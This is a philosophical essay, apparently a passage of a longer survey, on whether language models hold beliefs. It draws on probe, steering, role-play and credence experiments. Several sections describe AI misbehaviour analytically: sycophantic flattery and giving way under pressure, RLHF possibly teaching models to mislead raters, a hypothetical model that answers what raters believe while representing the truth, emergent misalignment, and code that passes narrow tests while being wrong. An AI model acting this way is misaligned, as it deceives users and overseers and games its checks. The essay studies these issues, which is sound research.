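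Researchers test whether a model uses a representation of truth by changing its activations. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, then altered the activations along the truth direction and checked whether the answer changed. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as evidence of use but say a general test is difficult. True beliefs help someone who wants to deceive as much as someone who wants to inform, so we can't predict how a change of belief will affect the output without knowing what else the model is doing.

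### The criteria applied

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to language models that generate text one token at a time. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and on single attention heads, which are small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

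Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models distinguish true from false statements well, and that pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changes what the models do. Coherence was only moderate across the models. When probes were trained on varied data, their directions stayed consistent from one subject to another. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads. They conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by a fairly simple causal role.

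The result on uniformity is limited evidence that a model has a common signal for truth. If truth about cities lies along one axis and truth about numbers along another at right angles to it, training on both subjects could produce a probe along the diagonal. That probe would separate true from false in both subjects, even though the model has no common signal. To rule this out, researchers have to test the probe on subjects absent from its training, as Azaria and Mitchell did.

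The evidence that models use these signals also varies with the task. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) identified a "belief axis" in models' activations as they assessed problems, but shifting the activations along it did not change their final solutions. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) collected wrong answers from models whose replies to a follow-up question indicated that they had the right information. The models sometimes retracted these answers but usually did not. People also fail to use what they know, so this doesn't rule out belief. But if altering a signal changes how a model answers "true or false?", that does not show that the model would use the same signal in other tasks.

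### Truth signals while a model plays a part

A person playing Aristotle can say that the sun goes round the earth without believing it. If a truth probe measures a model's beliefs, its scores should stay the same when the model plays Aristotle.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They asked it yes-or-no questions and recorded its activations as it processed each possible answer. Using general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, they found a direction in the activations that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, wrong answers scored as more factual than right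 ones on this measure.

The probe might only have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give. So Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe that also had to work on opposite day, and tested it during longer conversations. In one, a model claimed to be conscious, and in another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. The probe still scored general facts roughly correctly, but its scores on questions about the topic of the conversation reversed. The model's own answers also changed. It answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly before the conversation and none afterward, though it was still right about 95% of general facts.

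Lampinen and colleagues had placed these conversations in Gemma's input as if Gemma had written them. A conversation that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect. When they gave Gemma a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the signal switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories changed the signal much less, even one about a civilisation living inside the sun.

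Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) obtained a different result with historical characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, play figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since both kinds are false, a probe that detects truth should score them alike.

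Prompts made the models speak in character but barely changed what the models represented as true. Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 300 questions and answers per character. This raised the scores of the character's false opinions by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Open Character Training, a more elaborate method that trains a model on a written account of a character's outlook, raised them by 0.12.

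The largest change came from models fine-tuned on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, rather than trained to play a character. This fine-tuning makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called "emergent misalignment". In such a model, the probe's scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them rose by 0.28. The truth direction had also turned by about 55 degrees, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model to avoid using an outdated one.

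These findings don't directly contradict those of Lampinen and colleagues, because the two groups used different models and questions. Darwin's views about light are also unlike a chatbot's claims about itself. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's part of the conversation, whereas Lampinen and colleagues looked at answers in the model's part. However, Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements made little difference. Together, the experiments show that a truth signal can persist in some kinds of role-play and reverse in others.

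### What a reversal would mean

If a model's signal for "Chakras have healing power" changes from false to true during a conversation, the model might have acquired a belief in chakras, but this is hard to accept as a general explanation. In the scripted argument, the signal changed with every speaker, and a person who reads both parts of a dialogue aloud doesn't change her mind at each line.

The probe might instead have detected what the speaker portrayed by the model would stand by, rather than what is true. At the start of a conversation that speaker is a well-informed assistant, so the signal matches the truth, and later it matches the views of the guru. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, on which the model's representations adapt to its current role. The weak effect of stories fits this explanation, because in a story the model is the author, who doesn't stand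 by what the characters say. If the signal marked whatever was true in the text, a story about people living in the sun should have changed it as much as a conversation did.

On this reading, the reversed signal correctly registers that the guru would affirm the sentence, so it is not a false belief. It is more like Mary's imagining that the butler was the murderer, which involved no false belief about a real crime.

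This reading fits Llama less well. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a separate probe to distinguish statements a character would endorse from statements he would reject, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. So Llama seems to represent what a character would accept separately from what is true, and role-play seems to leave the truth signal mostly unchanged.

A reversal might also mean that the model still distinguishes true from false but now encodes the distinction differently, so the old probe misclassifies statements. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same probe still classified general facts correctly, which counts against a wholesale change in encoding. But the encoding could have changed only for the topic under discussion. Researchers could test this by training a new probe on that topic during the conversation and checking whether it also works in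 other conversations where the model has a different role.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, show how hard it can be to read an attitude from a representation. They told models that Anna believes a cup is blue although it is really red. The models answered "blue" when asked about Anna and "red" when asked about the world. Steele and colleagues attribute this to a "slot" that holds a colour and a "router" that selects the colour that answers the question. They also transferred the state for what Anna believes into the place from which the model reads what is real. A web summary of the paper, under the same title, reports that in three models this moved the answer about reality between 87% and 95% of the way towards the transferred colour. The slot seems to hold "blue" in the same form whether it is Anna's opinion or a fact,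 so a probe of the slot alone couldn't distinguish the two.

If a changed signal reflects a changed belief, the change should outlast the role and affect what the model does elsewhere. When Lampinen and colleagues added a final exchange in which the model reviewed the chakra conversation and criticised its own answers, the signal moved partway back towards the truth. The changes from emergent misalignment look more like changes of belief, because they are in the model's weights and affect subjects outside the training material. Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether models would defend their false claims when challenged. The misaligned Llama defended 56% of them, and the version fine-tuned on a character's answers defended 14%. But a model trained with Open Character Training defended 62% with a much smaller change in its truth signal, so what a model defends can differ from what a probe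 detects.

Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria apply to a model at a single time and leave open how stable its beliefs must be. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest, though, that new information in a conversation should not generally make a model drop its beliefs. If stability became a fifth criterion, a signal that reversed whenever the speaker changed would fail it, even if the signal was accurate on the first question each model was asked.

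### Tracking the truth and answering to it

Herrmann and Levinstein say they are interested in the parts of belief that track truth and guide action, and they don't ask what would make a truth tag defective. They see no need for a separate requirement that a tag can misrepresent, since any truth tag can be attached to a false sentence. This shows that a tag can be incorrect in the sense of having a false content, but leaves open whether that alone makes it defective.

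A language model could have a signal for what most people would assert that agrees with the truth on 950 of 1,000 statements. The signal would be fairly coherent, because people seldom assert both a sentence and its negation, and it would have the same form for every subject. The model would use it constantly, because what people would assert is an excellent guide to what they write. The signal would therefore do well on all four criteria, yet it would mark the other 50 statements, which are popular falsehoods, as if they were true. Whether those count as mistakes depends on whether the signal's function is to register truth or opinion.

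The test set with four kinds of statement would show that this signal follows opinion. If a signal instead followed the truth even where opinion was wrong, the test couldn't show whether truth was its standard of correctness, because a state can track the truth without having that standard.

The use criterion comes closest to testing for a standard. Herrmann and Levinstein expect a model to generally do better at its tasks when its tags become more accurate. On Papineau's theory, a tag has the function of being right if training kept it because it improved the output when it was right. An experiment on a finished model shows what the tag contributes now, which is some evidence, but not proof, of why training kept it. The history is easier to work out in the artificial language. A signal that marks a false first pair as true makes the next prediction worse, and training favours the signal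 because it is usually right. A wrong signal there fails in the same weak sense as a false leopard call.

Normativists will think the criteria miss something about belief. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a model represented truth badly and its errors made no difference to its performance, there would be no point in calling those representations beliefs. For a normativist, a false belief is defective even when it makes no difference to anything, as with a spectator's mistake about a disc that can't affect the last move.

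A functionalist can call a state a belief without the truth standard, but needs more evidence of how the model uses the state than the true-or-false tests provide. Suppose researchers alter a model's tag for "The bridge is closed". If this changes only whether the model answers "true" or "false" to that sentence, the tag's role is about as narrow as that of Othello-GPT's board. If the model also recommends a different route, allows more time for the journey and suggests checking the ferry, the tag plays much more of the role of a belief.

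## A chat model rewarded for true answers

The chatbots that people normally use are pre-trained models that developers have trained further to answer questions. Developers can reward these models for telling the truth, and Hofweber and colleagues think this can supply the truth standard that, on their data-fitting argument, models with only pre-training lack. Suppose the words "Sydney" and "Australia" often appear together in a model's training data, and the model tends to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If developers reward it for answering "Canberra" because that is true, the internal states behind its answer gain the function of producing true answers, in addition to predicting text.

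### Three routes to a truth standard

Hofweber and colleagues describe the human feedback route most fully. If raters reward truthfulness, training keeps some of the model's internal states because they contribute to true answers. Truth can then become part of those states' standard of correctness, and the states can become beliefs.

Developers could also connect a model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it as a person's beliefs respond to what she sees. This works only if perception is generally accurate, or at least has the function of being accurate. The images must also come from the model's surroundings, because learning to process pictures from comic books, for example, wouldn't amount to perceiving anything.

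The remaining route is to pre-train the model on text that developers have selected because it is true. According to Hofweber and colleagues, text that merely happens to be true isn't enough. Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same million articles in the same order. One company chose the articles because they were true. The other chose them because they were short, and by luck they are all true. The finished networks have identical weights, but only the first company's network is a candidate for having beliefs, because a standard of correctness depends on what a state is supposed to do, not on what it does by luck.

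Two identical networks could differ in this way, just as instruments can. The coloured alcohol in a glass ornament might rise and fall with the temperature exactly as it does in a thermometer. If the alcohol gets stuck, the ornament hasn't given a wrong reading, because nobody made it to give readings.

The example of the two companies depends on the second company's luck. A company that chose physics textbooks for their clear prose would also get mostly true text, but not by luck, because the textbooks' authors and editors had removed errors. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) calls an output "answerable" to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. A model can inherit answerability from its training text if the people who wrote or edited the text corrected it against the facts. Propaganda may leave equally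 lasting patterns in a model, but its writers revised it for its effect on an audience. The paper doesn't offer a theory of belief, but the distinction suggests that why people corrected a text may matter as much as why a company chose it.

### Raters who share a misconception

Hofweber and colleagues themselves worry that human raters reward what they believe to be true, whether or not it is true. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes such fine-tuning as making a model more likely to produce outputs labelled as true, and those labels can be wrong.

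Suppose raters compare a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions. They know the right answer to 92. On each of the other 8, they share a misconception, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They always prefer the answer they believe, and the model earns a point whenever it gives that answer.

| What the model does | Points on the 92 questions | Points on the 8 questions | Total |
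|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true answer | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| Always gives the answer the raters believe | 92 | 8 | 100 |

On the 92 questions, true answers earn more reward than false ones, but a model that follows the truth earns the same reward as one that follows the raters. On the 8 questions, false answers earn more. If the model starts out answering "Canberra" 70% of the time, training will lower that percentage.

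The raters could look up some answers. If they check a proportion *q* of their comparisons and rely on their own opinion for the rest, the true answer to each of the 8 questions earns an average of *q* points and the false one earns 1 − *q*. The true answer earns more only if they check more than half of their comparisons. If they check a quarter, "Sydney" earns an average of 0.75 points and "Canberra" earns 0.25.

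A pre-trained model may already have a signal for popular opinion, and further training might connect the model's answers to that signal. The model would then repeat other popular mistakes that no rater had seen, without having to learn each one separately. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues more generally that language models have access to truths only through the people who provide their text and ratings, and that people can easily distort both.

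A child whose teachers all say that Sydney is the capital of Australia still ends up with a belief about Australia, though a false one, however good her marks are. Hofweber and colleagues add that people face a similar problem with perception, which might connect them only to how things appear. But the raters' marks are supposed to give the model its standard of correctness, while the child already had beliefs, with whatever standard beliefs have, before she started school, so her teachers' marks don't have to provide it.

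### Whether training selects truth or opinion

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that human feedback can give a model tasks at which it succeeds only by tracking the truth. He draws on Nicholas Shea's view that an outcome of a behaviour counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilise the behaviour in the past. Pre-training stabilises probable continuations of text, whether or not they are true. But raters can reject an answer because it is false, and its falsehood then helps explain why the model stops giving it.

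Williams illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, few people hear about it at first, and nobody retrains the model. The answer "Warsaw" is then a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

The raters in this example would still approve of "Warsaw" until they heard the news, so one could also describe the model's task as saying what raters believe. Both descriptions are plausible for the 92 questions. The raters believe that Paris is the capital of France because it is, so the truth explains the reward through their belief. But only the raters' beliefs explain all 100 rewards. A defender of the truth standard might point out that the vervets' leopard call had the function of indicating leopards even when 95 in 100 calls were false. However, the false calls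 did the vervets no good, and selection kept the call because of the true ones, whereas the model's false answers about Sydney earned as much reward as its true answers about Paris.

A stronger reply is that rewards based on a trainer's beliefs can select for something other than agreement with the trainer. Suppose a trainer rewards a dog for barking at suitcases that she believes contain drugs. If the dog can smell the drugs but has no clue to what the trainer thinks, it will learn to bark at drugs, even if the trainer is wrong about a few suitcases. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text that contains evidence both of what is true and of what people think. Whether the reward selects for following truth or opinion depends on which of them the model's existing states let it follow, and following opinion earns more reward wherever the two differ.

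*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a language model's representations are at first of which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in annotations of the model's outputs. The argument concerns the history of selection that teleosemantic theories require a state to have. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière also require the state to carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain. They think language models can meet both conditions, whereas the conference paper argues that they face serious obstacles to meeting the selection condition.

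Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, also doubts that selection connects a model's states to the world. He argues that teleosemantics became credible through cases of animals that selection shaped for activities such as feeding and fleeing, while training selects language models for adequate language. Their selection history connects them to the world only through human raters. An indirect connection doesn't seem to be a problem in itself, since the dog's training also depends on her trainer's beliefs, but the dog, unlike the model, can smell the drugs herself.

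These objections differ from the doubt that Hofweber and colleagues raise. If the model's states represent what people believe, then the state that produces the answer "Sydney" isn't false, because people believe that Sydney is the capital. If the states represent Australia but are only supposed to match the raters' opinions, then that state is false but not defective.

| View | What the state behind "Sydney" represents | Is it false? | Is it defective? |
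|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, if the model's task is to name capitals | What the capital is | Yes | Yes |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | What people believe the capital is | No | No |
| The doubt about raters | What the capital is | Yes | No |

Williams proposes an experiment that might help determine what a model's internal structure represents. Researchers could alter the model's activations so that their pattern more closely matches either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistics of the words. The two probably differ for pairs like Australia and Sydney. If the model relies on the real relations, matching those more closely should improve its performance more. Researchers should measure performance by how many answers are true for a model trained with human feedback, and by how probable the continuations are for a pre-trained model. To address the doubt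 about raters, they would also need to test a third pattern that matches what raters believe.

So far, researchers have carried out only parts of such a test. Merullo and colleagues found a vector that makes some models replace a country with its capital. When they added it in the middle of processing, "China" tended to become "Beijing" and "Somalia" to become "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. Chen and colleagues moved two models' activations away from a city's real coordinates, and the models became worse at identifying the city's country. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues didn't compare this with a change to the word statistics. Both models had learned only by predicting text, so on his view the researchers should have measured how probable the models' answers were rather than whether they were true.

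### Rewards from running code and checking proofs

Developers can sometimes decide what to reward without relying on a person's opinion. If the model writes a program, they can run it, and if it writes a proof, they can give it to a proof checker, software that verifies each step.

A program can check whether 91 is prime by dividing it by smaller numbers, and nobody has to know the answer beforehand. The program finds that 91 is 7 × 13, whereas a rater might reward a model for saying that 91 is prime, as many people would. If a checker like this could settle all 100 questions in the earlier example, the truthful model would earn 100 points and the model that follows the raters would earn 92.

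A checker still selects only for what it checks. Suppose the model has to write a program that recognises primes, and it writes one that accepts any number not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. If the developers test the program only on numbers from 7 to 48, it passes every test, even though it wrongly accepts 49. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the theorem correctly expresses the question somebody wanted to answer. And a program can check whether Canberra is the capital of Australia only by consulting a list that people have compiled.

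Reynolds thinks that a checker's rewards should not be treated as just another form of approval, and that raters' approval should not be treated as aimed at truth. The important difference is the target against which developers compute the reward. Suppose training keeps a state that represents 91 as 7 × 13 because the state helped the model pass a division test. The truth of the state's content then explains the reward, and no one's beliefs are part of the explanation. This makes a truth standard, in the weak, functional sense, much easier to defend for such a state than for one that was rewarded for pleasing raters.

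### Flattery and guessing

Language models sometimes flatter users by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. According to Reynolds, a sycophantic model accurately tracks the wrong target. Raters approve of agreement, deference and a confident tone, and feedback can make a model's behaviour follow this fact closely. Reynolds cites 2026 work by Shapira and colleagues as showing the risk of assuming that feedback based on human preferences aims at truth.

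*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that models abandoned well-supported positions under fairly simple social pressure, as one would expect if their answers follow the user's opinion. The result doesn't show that raters taught them to give way, since people also give way in the text that models learn to predict.

Researchers disagree about whether feedback also teaches models to mislead their raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) argued that it can, without anyone intending it. *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025) reviewed that paper's code and experiments and questioned a significant portion of its findings.

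The possibility matters even if that evidence is weak, because raters reward answers, not internal states. A model might represent Canberra as the capital, represent its raters as thinking the capital is Sydney, and answer "Sydney". It would earn all 100 points in the earlier example and still represent the capital accurately. Hofweber and colleagues assume that a model's internal states have a suitable causal connection to what it writes. They say their method of measuring belief, which relies on a model's answers, would not work for a model that had learned to lie.

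Even a grader who knows all the right answers may encourage guessing rather than belief. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a 20% chance of being right then averages 0.2 points by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Leo was in the same position when he could win £100 by naming a card and lose nothing if he was wrong. His guess failed if it was false, even though he didn't believe it.

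If a wrong answer costs 3 points instead, and the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3.

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 0.75, so the model does better to say "I don't know" when its answer is less likely than that to be right. Both schemes reward truth, and either might make truth the standard of correctness for the states behind the answers. But only the second gives the model a reason to distinguish answers it has good evidence for from those that are only its best guess.

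### Why truth brings consistency

Hofweber and colleagues hold that a truth standard also makes a model subject to norms of consistency. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but pre-training text is full of them, and a model that fits that text well may contradict itself too. This is not a fault if the model is judged only as a predictor, but it becomes one once the model's states are supposed to be true, because at least one of any set of contradictory states must be false.

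They apply the same reasoning to credences, which are degrees of confidence. To measure a model's credence that p, they consider the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "indeed". They do the same for the ways of disagreeing. The credence is then

agreement ÷ (agreement + disagreement).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.48 to agreeing that Canberra is the capital, 0.32 to disagreeing and 0.20 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.6.

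Suppose it also has a credence of 0.6 that Canberra is *not* the capital. The laws of probability require these two credences to add up to 1, and Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by James Joyce to explain why a model that aims at truth should obey them. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by counting a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0, then adding up the squared distances between the credences and these values. If Canberra is the capital, the model's score is

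(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52.

If Canberra isn't the capital, the score is also 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each proposition, the score would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in either case, so the model would be more accurate. Joyce proved in 1998 that credences can always be improved in this way if they break the laws of probability, but not always if they obey them.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, from consistency to truth. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains how developers can use a model's own responses to check whether its probabilities are coherent, and penalise it if they aren't, without labels or human feedback. A model with a credence of 0.9 that Sydney is Australia's capital and 0.1 that it isn't would pass such a check. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues similarly about content that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something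 other than coherence must determine which fits our world.

Rewarding a model for raters' approval may even make it less consistent. Suppose the raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that a country's parliament always meets in its capital, and that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra. If they never consider these opinions together, they will reward the model for expressing each one, so it can earn every reward only by contradicting itself. If the model's states are supposed only to match the raters' opinions, the argument from truth gives no reason to call this a fault.

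When a chat model contradicts itself, it is also hard to tell whether it has failed to meet the standard that fine-tuning gave it or has learned contradictory text well. In related work, Hase, Hofweber and others trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose consistency they could control. The model's probabilities tracked how inconsistent the text was. Hofweber and colleagues take this as largely favourable to the idea that rational norms affect language models, but one would expect the same of a model that only fits its data. When the researchers tried to update the model's beliefs, it fell far short of an ideal reasoner.

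### Finding out about new errors

Suppose that training has given a model's states a truth standard, and Poland then moves its capital to Kraków. The state behind "Warsaw" is now defective, but this gives the model no way to find out. Reynolds argues that a system's representations can have content and conditions for being correct even though the system can't detect and repair a fresh error. He calls the ability to do this "corrective control" and says that it has five requirements, which a chat model with a search tool might meet as follows:

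1. **Access:** news of the change reaches the system.
2. **Detection:** the system registers that the news conflicts with "Warsaw".
3. **Independence:** the check doesn't just repeat the original error, as it probably would if a second copy of the same model did the checking from memory.
4. **Attribution:** the conflict is specific enough to show what needs to change.
5. **Uptake:** the system can change its answer in time.

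A system may meet only some of these requirements. Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the readings drift. Everyone ignores the alerts, so the system lacks uptake but meets the other requirements.

A proof checker may meet all five requirements during training, but only for the claims it covers and only while it is running. After training, the model keeps what it learned from past corrections but can't use the checker to correct new mistakes. If a user corrects a chat model's answer from "Warsaw" to "Kraków", the model may answer correctly for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change, so it may tell the next user "Warsaw" again.

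Reynolds predicts that each addition to a model will help only with tasks that need what it supplies. A search tool, for example, should help a medical model answer questions about published guidelines but not questions that depend on measuring a particular patient. A camera should help a model more with classifying the objects in front of it than with making precise measurements. Reynolds has designed tests of these predictions but says that simulated data can't confirm them. If the predictions are right, the camera that Hofweber and colleagues propose would connect a model to the truth about some subjects but leave it as dependent on text as before for others.

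Reynolds doesn't make corrective control a condition of belief. Murray Shanahan comes closer, since he holds that a believer must be able to check its beliefs against external reality. That requirement would explain why a model with access only to text seems further from belief than a child with the same wrong answer about Australia. The child can visit Canberra, or look at a map, and find out she was wrong.

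How demanding this condition is depends on what counts as checking. Reynolds discusses Izzy, a character invented by Mandelkern and Linzen, who has lived in a sensory-deprivation chamber since birth and reaches the world only through a text screen. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that his words still refer to things outside the chamber. He seems to have beliefs about those things too, and if he does, a believer doesn't need to perceive what the belief is about. Izzy can still check his beliefs in a weaker sense by asking questions and comparing the replies, and a chat model with a search tool can do something similar. But if belief required a working connection, the model would stop believing that Paris is in France whenever the search tool failed. A more plausible condition would require a general capacity to discover errors, which a person keeps when she loses her phone.

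### Whether a truth standard would be enough

The philosopher Hernandez Flowerman also starts from the literature on the norms of belief but reaches a less favourable conclusion than Hofweber and colleagues. She distinguishes three kinds of view. The first denies that there is any norm of belief. "Mere constitutivist" accounts accept a norm, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, while normativist accounts accept a more substantial one. She argues that if either of the last two is correct, language models, given their structure, can't have attitudes like beliefs or intentions. Someone who accepts her argument and still wants to attribute beliefs to language models would have to deny, as Papineau does, that belief has a norm of its own.

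Hofweber and colleagues can resist this conclusion because they tie a state's standard of correctness to its function, and further training can change that function. On their account, though, a state can be "defective" only in the weak sense. Nobody thinks a thermometer has obligations because its makers designed it to be accurate, and a normativist who thinks believers are subject to a real "ought" will likewise want more than a history of rewards.

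Even on the weak reading, supplying a truth standard gives a model beliefs only if the sufficiency claim is at least nearly true. Leo's guess and the vervets' alarm calls are reasons to doubt that it is. Ruth's experience of the Müller-Lyer lines is a particular problem for the route through a camera, because it comes from perception, and a camera might give a model states of that kind. If the model measured the lines and from then on estimated their lengths correctly, while some internal state still represented the upper line as longer, that state would be more like Ruth's experience than like her belief.

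## Kidney screening and implanted false facts: belief judged by what a state does

A normativist needs to know whether a chat model's training rewarded true answers or merely popular ones. A functionalist instead needs to know what else the state that produces the answer "Canberra" does, such as whether it also affects how the model plans a trip to the Australian parliament.

Interpretivists judge what a system believes only by its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, cite Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them.

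Interpretivists and functionalists can disagree about two programs that give the same answers to every question about kidney disease. One program estimates each patient's risk and uses the estimate to answer, while the other looks up each answer in a table. An interpretivist has to treat them alike. A functionalist can say that only the first has a state that plays the role of a belief, because no single state in the second contributes to all the answers. Neither view requires the state to have truth as its standard of correctness.

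### Sixteen questions about one patient

If a doctor thinks that her patient Victor has a 20% chance of chronic kidney disease, her opinion will affect whether she tests him, how she describes his risk and what bets she would accept. Smolin and Wilder investigated whether the answers of language models fit together in this way. They used three subjects:

- **Kidney disease:** the model reads a patient's details, taken from a national health survey in the United States, and decides whether the patient should have a test.
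- **Werewolf:** in this party game, most players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. The model reads a transcript of a game from one player's point of view and judges whether another player is the werewolf.
- **Experiments:** the model reads about two conditions in a social science experiment and predicts which produced the higher average result.

For each subject, Smolin and Wilder put sixteen prompts about each of 500 cases to every model. Three prompts ask how likely something is, and one asks for a simple decision, such as whether to test Victor. The other twelve present four decision problems in three wordings each. For example, one wording tells the model to act if the probability is above 10%. Another says that missing a case is nine times as costly as a false alarm. The third offers a bet that wins 9 points if Victor has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't.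 If *p* is the probability that he has it, the bet is worth taking when

9*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, that is, when *p* > 1/10.

All three wordings therefore call for the same choice. A model that had a definite degree of belief about Victor and followed its instructions would choose the same way each time.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen answers about a case. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief. When a prompt asks for a probability, the model's answers should scatter around *z*. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation amounts to

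odds of "yes" = (odds given by *z* ÷ odds given by the threshold)^*b*,

where *b* is a positive number that measures how sharply the decision depends on *z*. A threshold of 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9. If *z* is 0.20 for Victor, his odds are 1/4, or 2.25 times the threshold. With *b* = 2, the odds of "yes" are 2.25², or about 5, so the model says "yes" about 84% of the time. For a patient with *z* = 0.05, it says "yes" about 18% of the time. With *b* = 0.5, these figures are 60% and 41%, so the answers would be only a weak guide to the model's degree of belief.

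The equation has to be this simple for the test to be very informative, because a single number could encode any pattern of answers if the rules for decoding it were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder require that a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely.

### How well one number predicts the answers

They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They fitted the equations on some cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also predicted probability answers from decisions.

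They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which for a yes-or-no decision measures how often the prediction is higher for a patient the model chose to test than for one it did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible equations did not noticeably improve the predictions.

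In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder left out one of the three wordings, one of the three subjects, or both when fitting the equations, then predicted the missing answers. Their predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the others. The weaker models also responded differently to equivalent wordings, often needing a higher probability to act when the prompt described the choice as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief without holding them directly as probabilities.

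They also asked whether a belief belongs to a model in general or to a model in one conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Different conversations with one model may therefore involve somewhat different beliefs about Victor.

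### What the number might measure

The number *z* is part of Smolin and Wilder's statistical model, and they have not located it inside any network. The sixteen answers might fit together only because they all depend on the same facts about Victor. Suppose sixteen doctors from the same medical school each answered only one of the questions about every patient and never talked to one another. One number per patient might predict all their answers, but it would measure how ill the patient looks to people with that training. It would not show that any of the doctors had an opinion that guided all sixteen answers.

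Unlike the sixteen doctors, a language model produces every answer from one set of weights. To find out whether the answers depend on a common state, a functionalist could look for activations that vary with *z*, alter them and see whether all sixteen answers change together. Smolin and Wilder think behavioural studies can help with this search by specifying what the internal state would have to explain. An interpretivist doesn't need the search, because she takes good enough prediction to settle whether the model has the belief.

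But accurate prediction may be too easy a test of belief. A hospital's risk calculator might compute the probability that Victor is ill from his age and blood pressure, and recommend a test if the probability exceeds 10%. That number would perfectly predict the calculator's recommendation, yet hardly anyone would say that the calculator believes Victor is ill. An interpretivist could answer that we can predict the calculator just as well from its formula, so we gain nothing by attributing beliefs to it. A functionalist would say that the number has only one use, like Othello-GPT's representation of the board. The language models used their estimates more widely, but only for single decisions about yes-or-no questions.

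The prompts also specified most of the goals, since twelve of the thirteen decisions came with a threshold or payoffs. Goldstein and Levinstein looked for stable goals in models' behaviour in games and found the evidence suggestive but not decisive. Smolin and Wilder's results are better evidence that capable models have something like degrees of belief than that they have desires of their own.

The predictions also do not show that a model's states have truth as their standard of correctness. The test compares a model's answers with one another, not with the patients' diagnoses, so a model that consistently rated healthy patients as high-risk and ill patients as low-risk could score as well as an accurate one. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that these are evidence of belief.

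### A credence for any model

For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder obtained from all the other answers. This gives some support to measuring a model's degree of belief with one question, as Hofweber and colleagues do. However, they divide the probability of assent by the total probability of assent and dissent, rather than asking the model to state a number.

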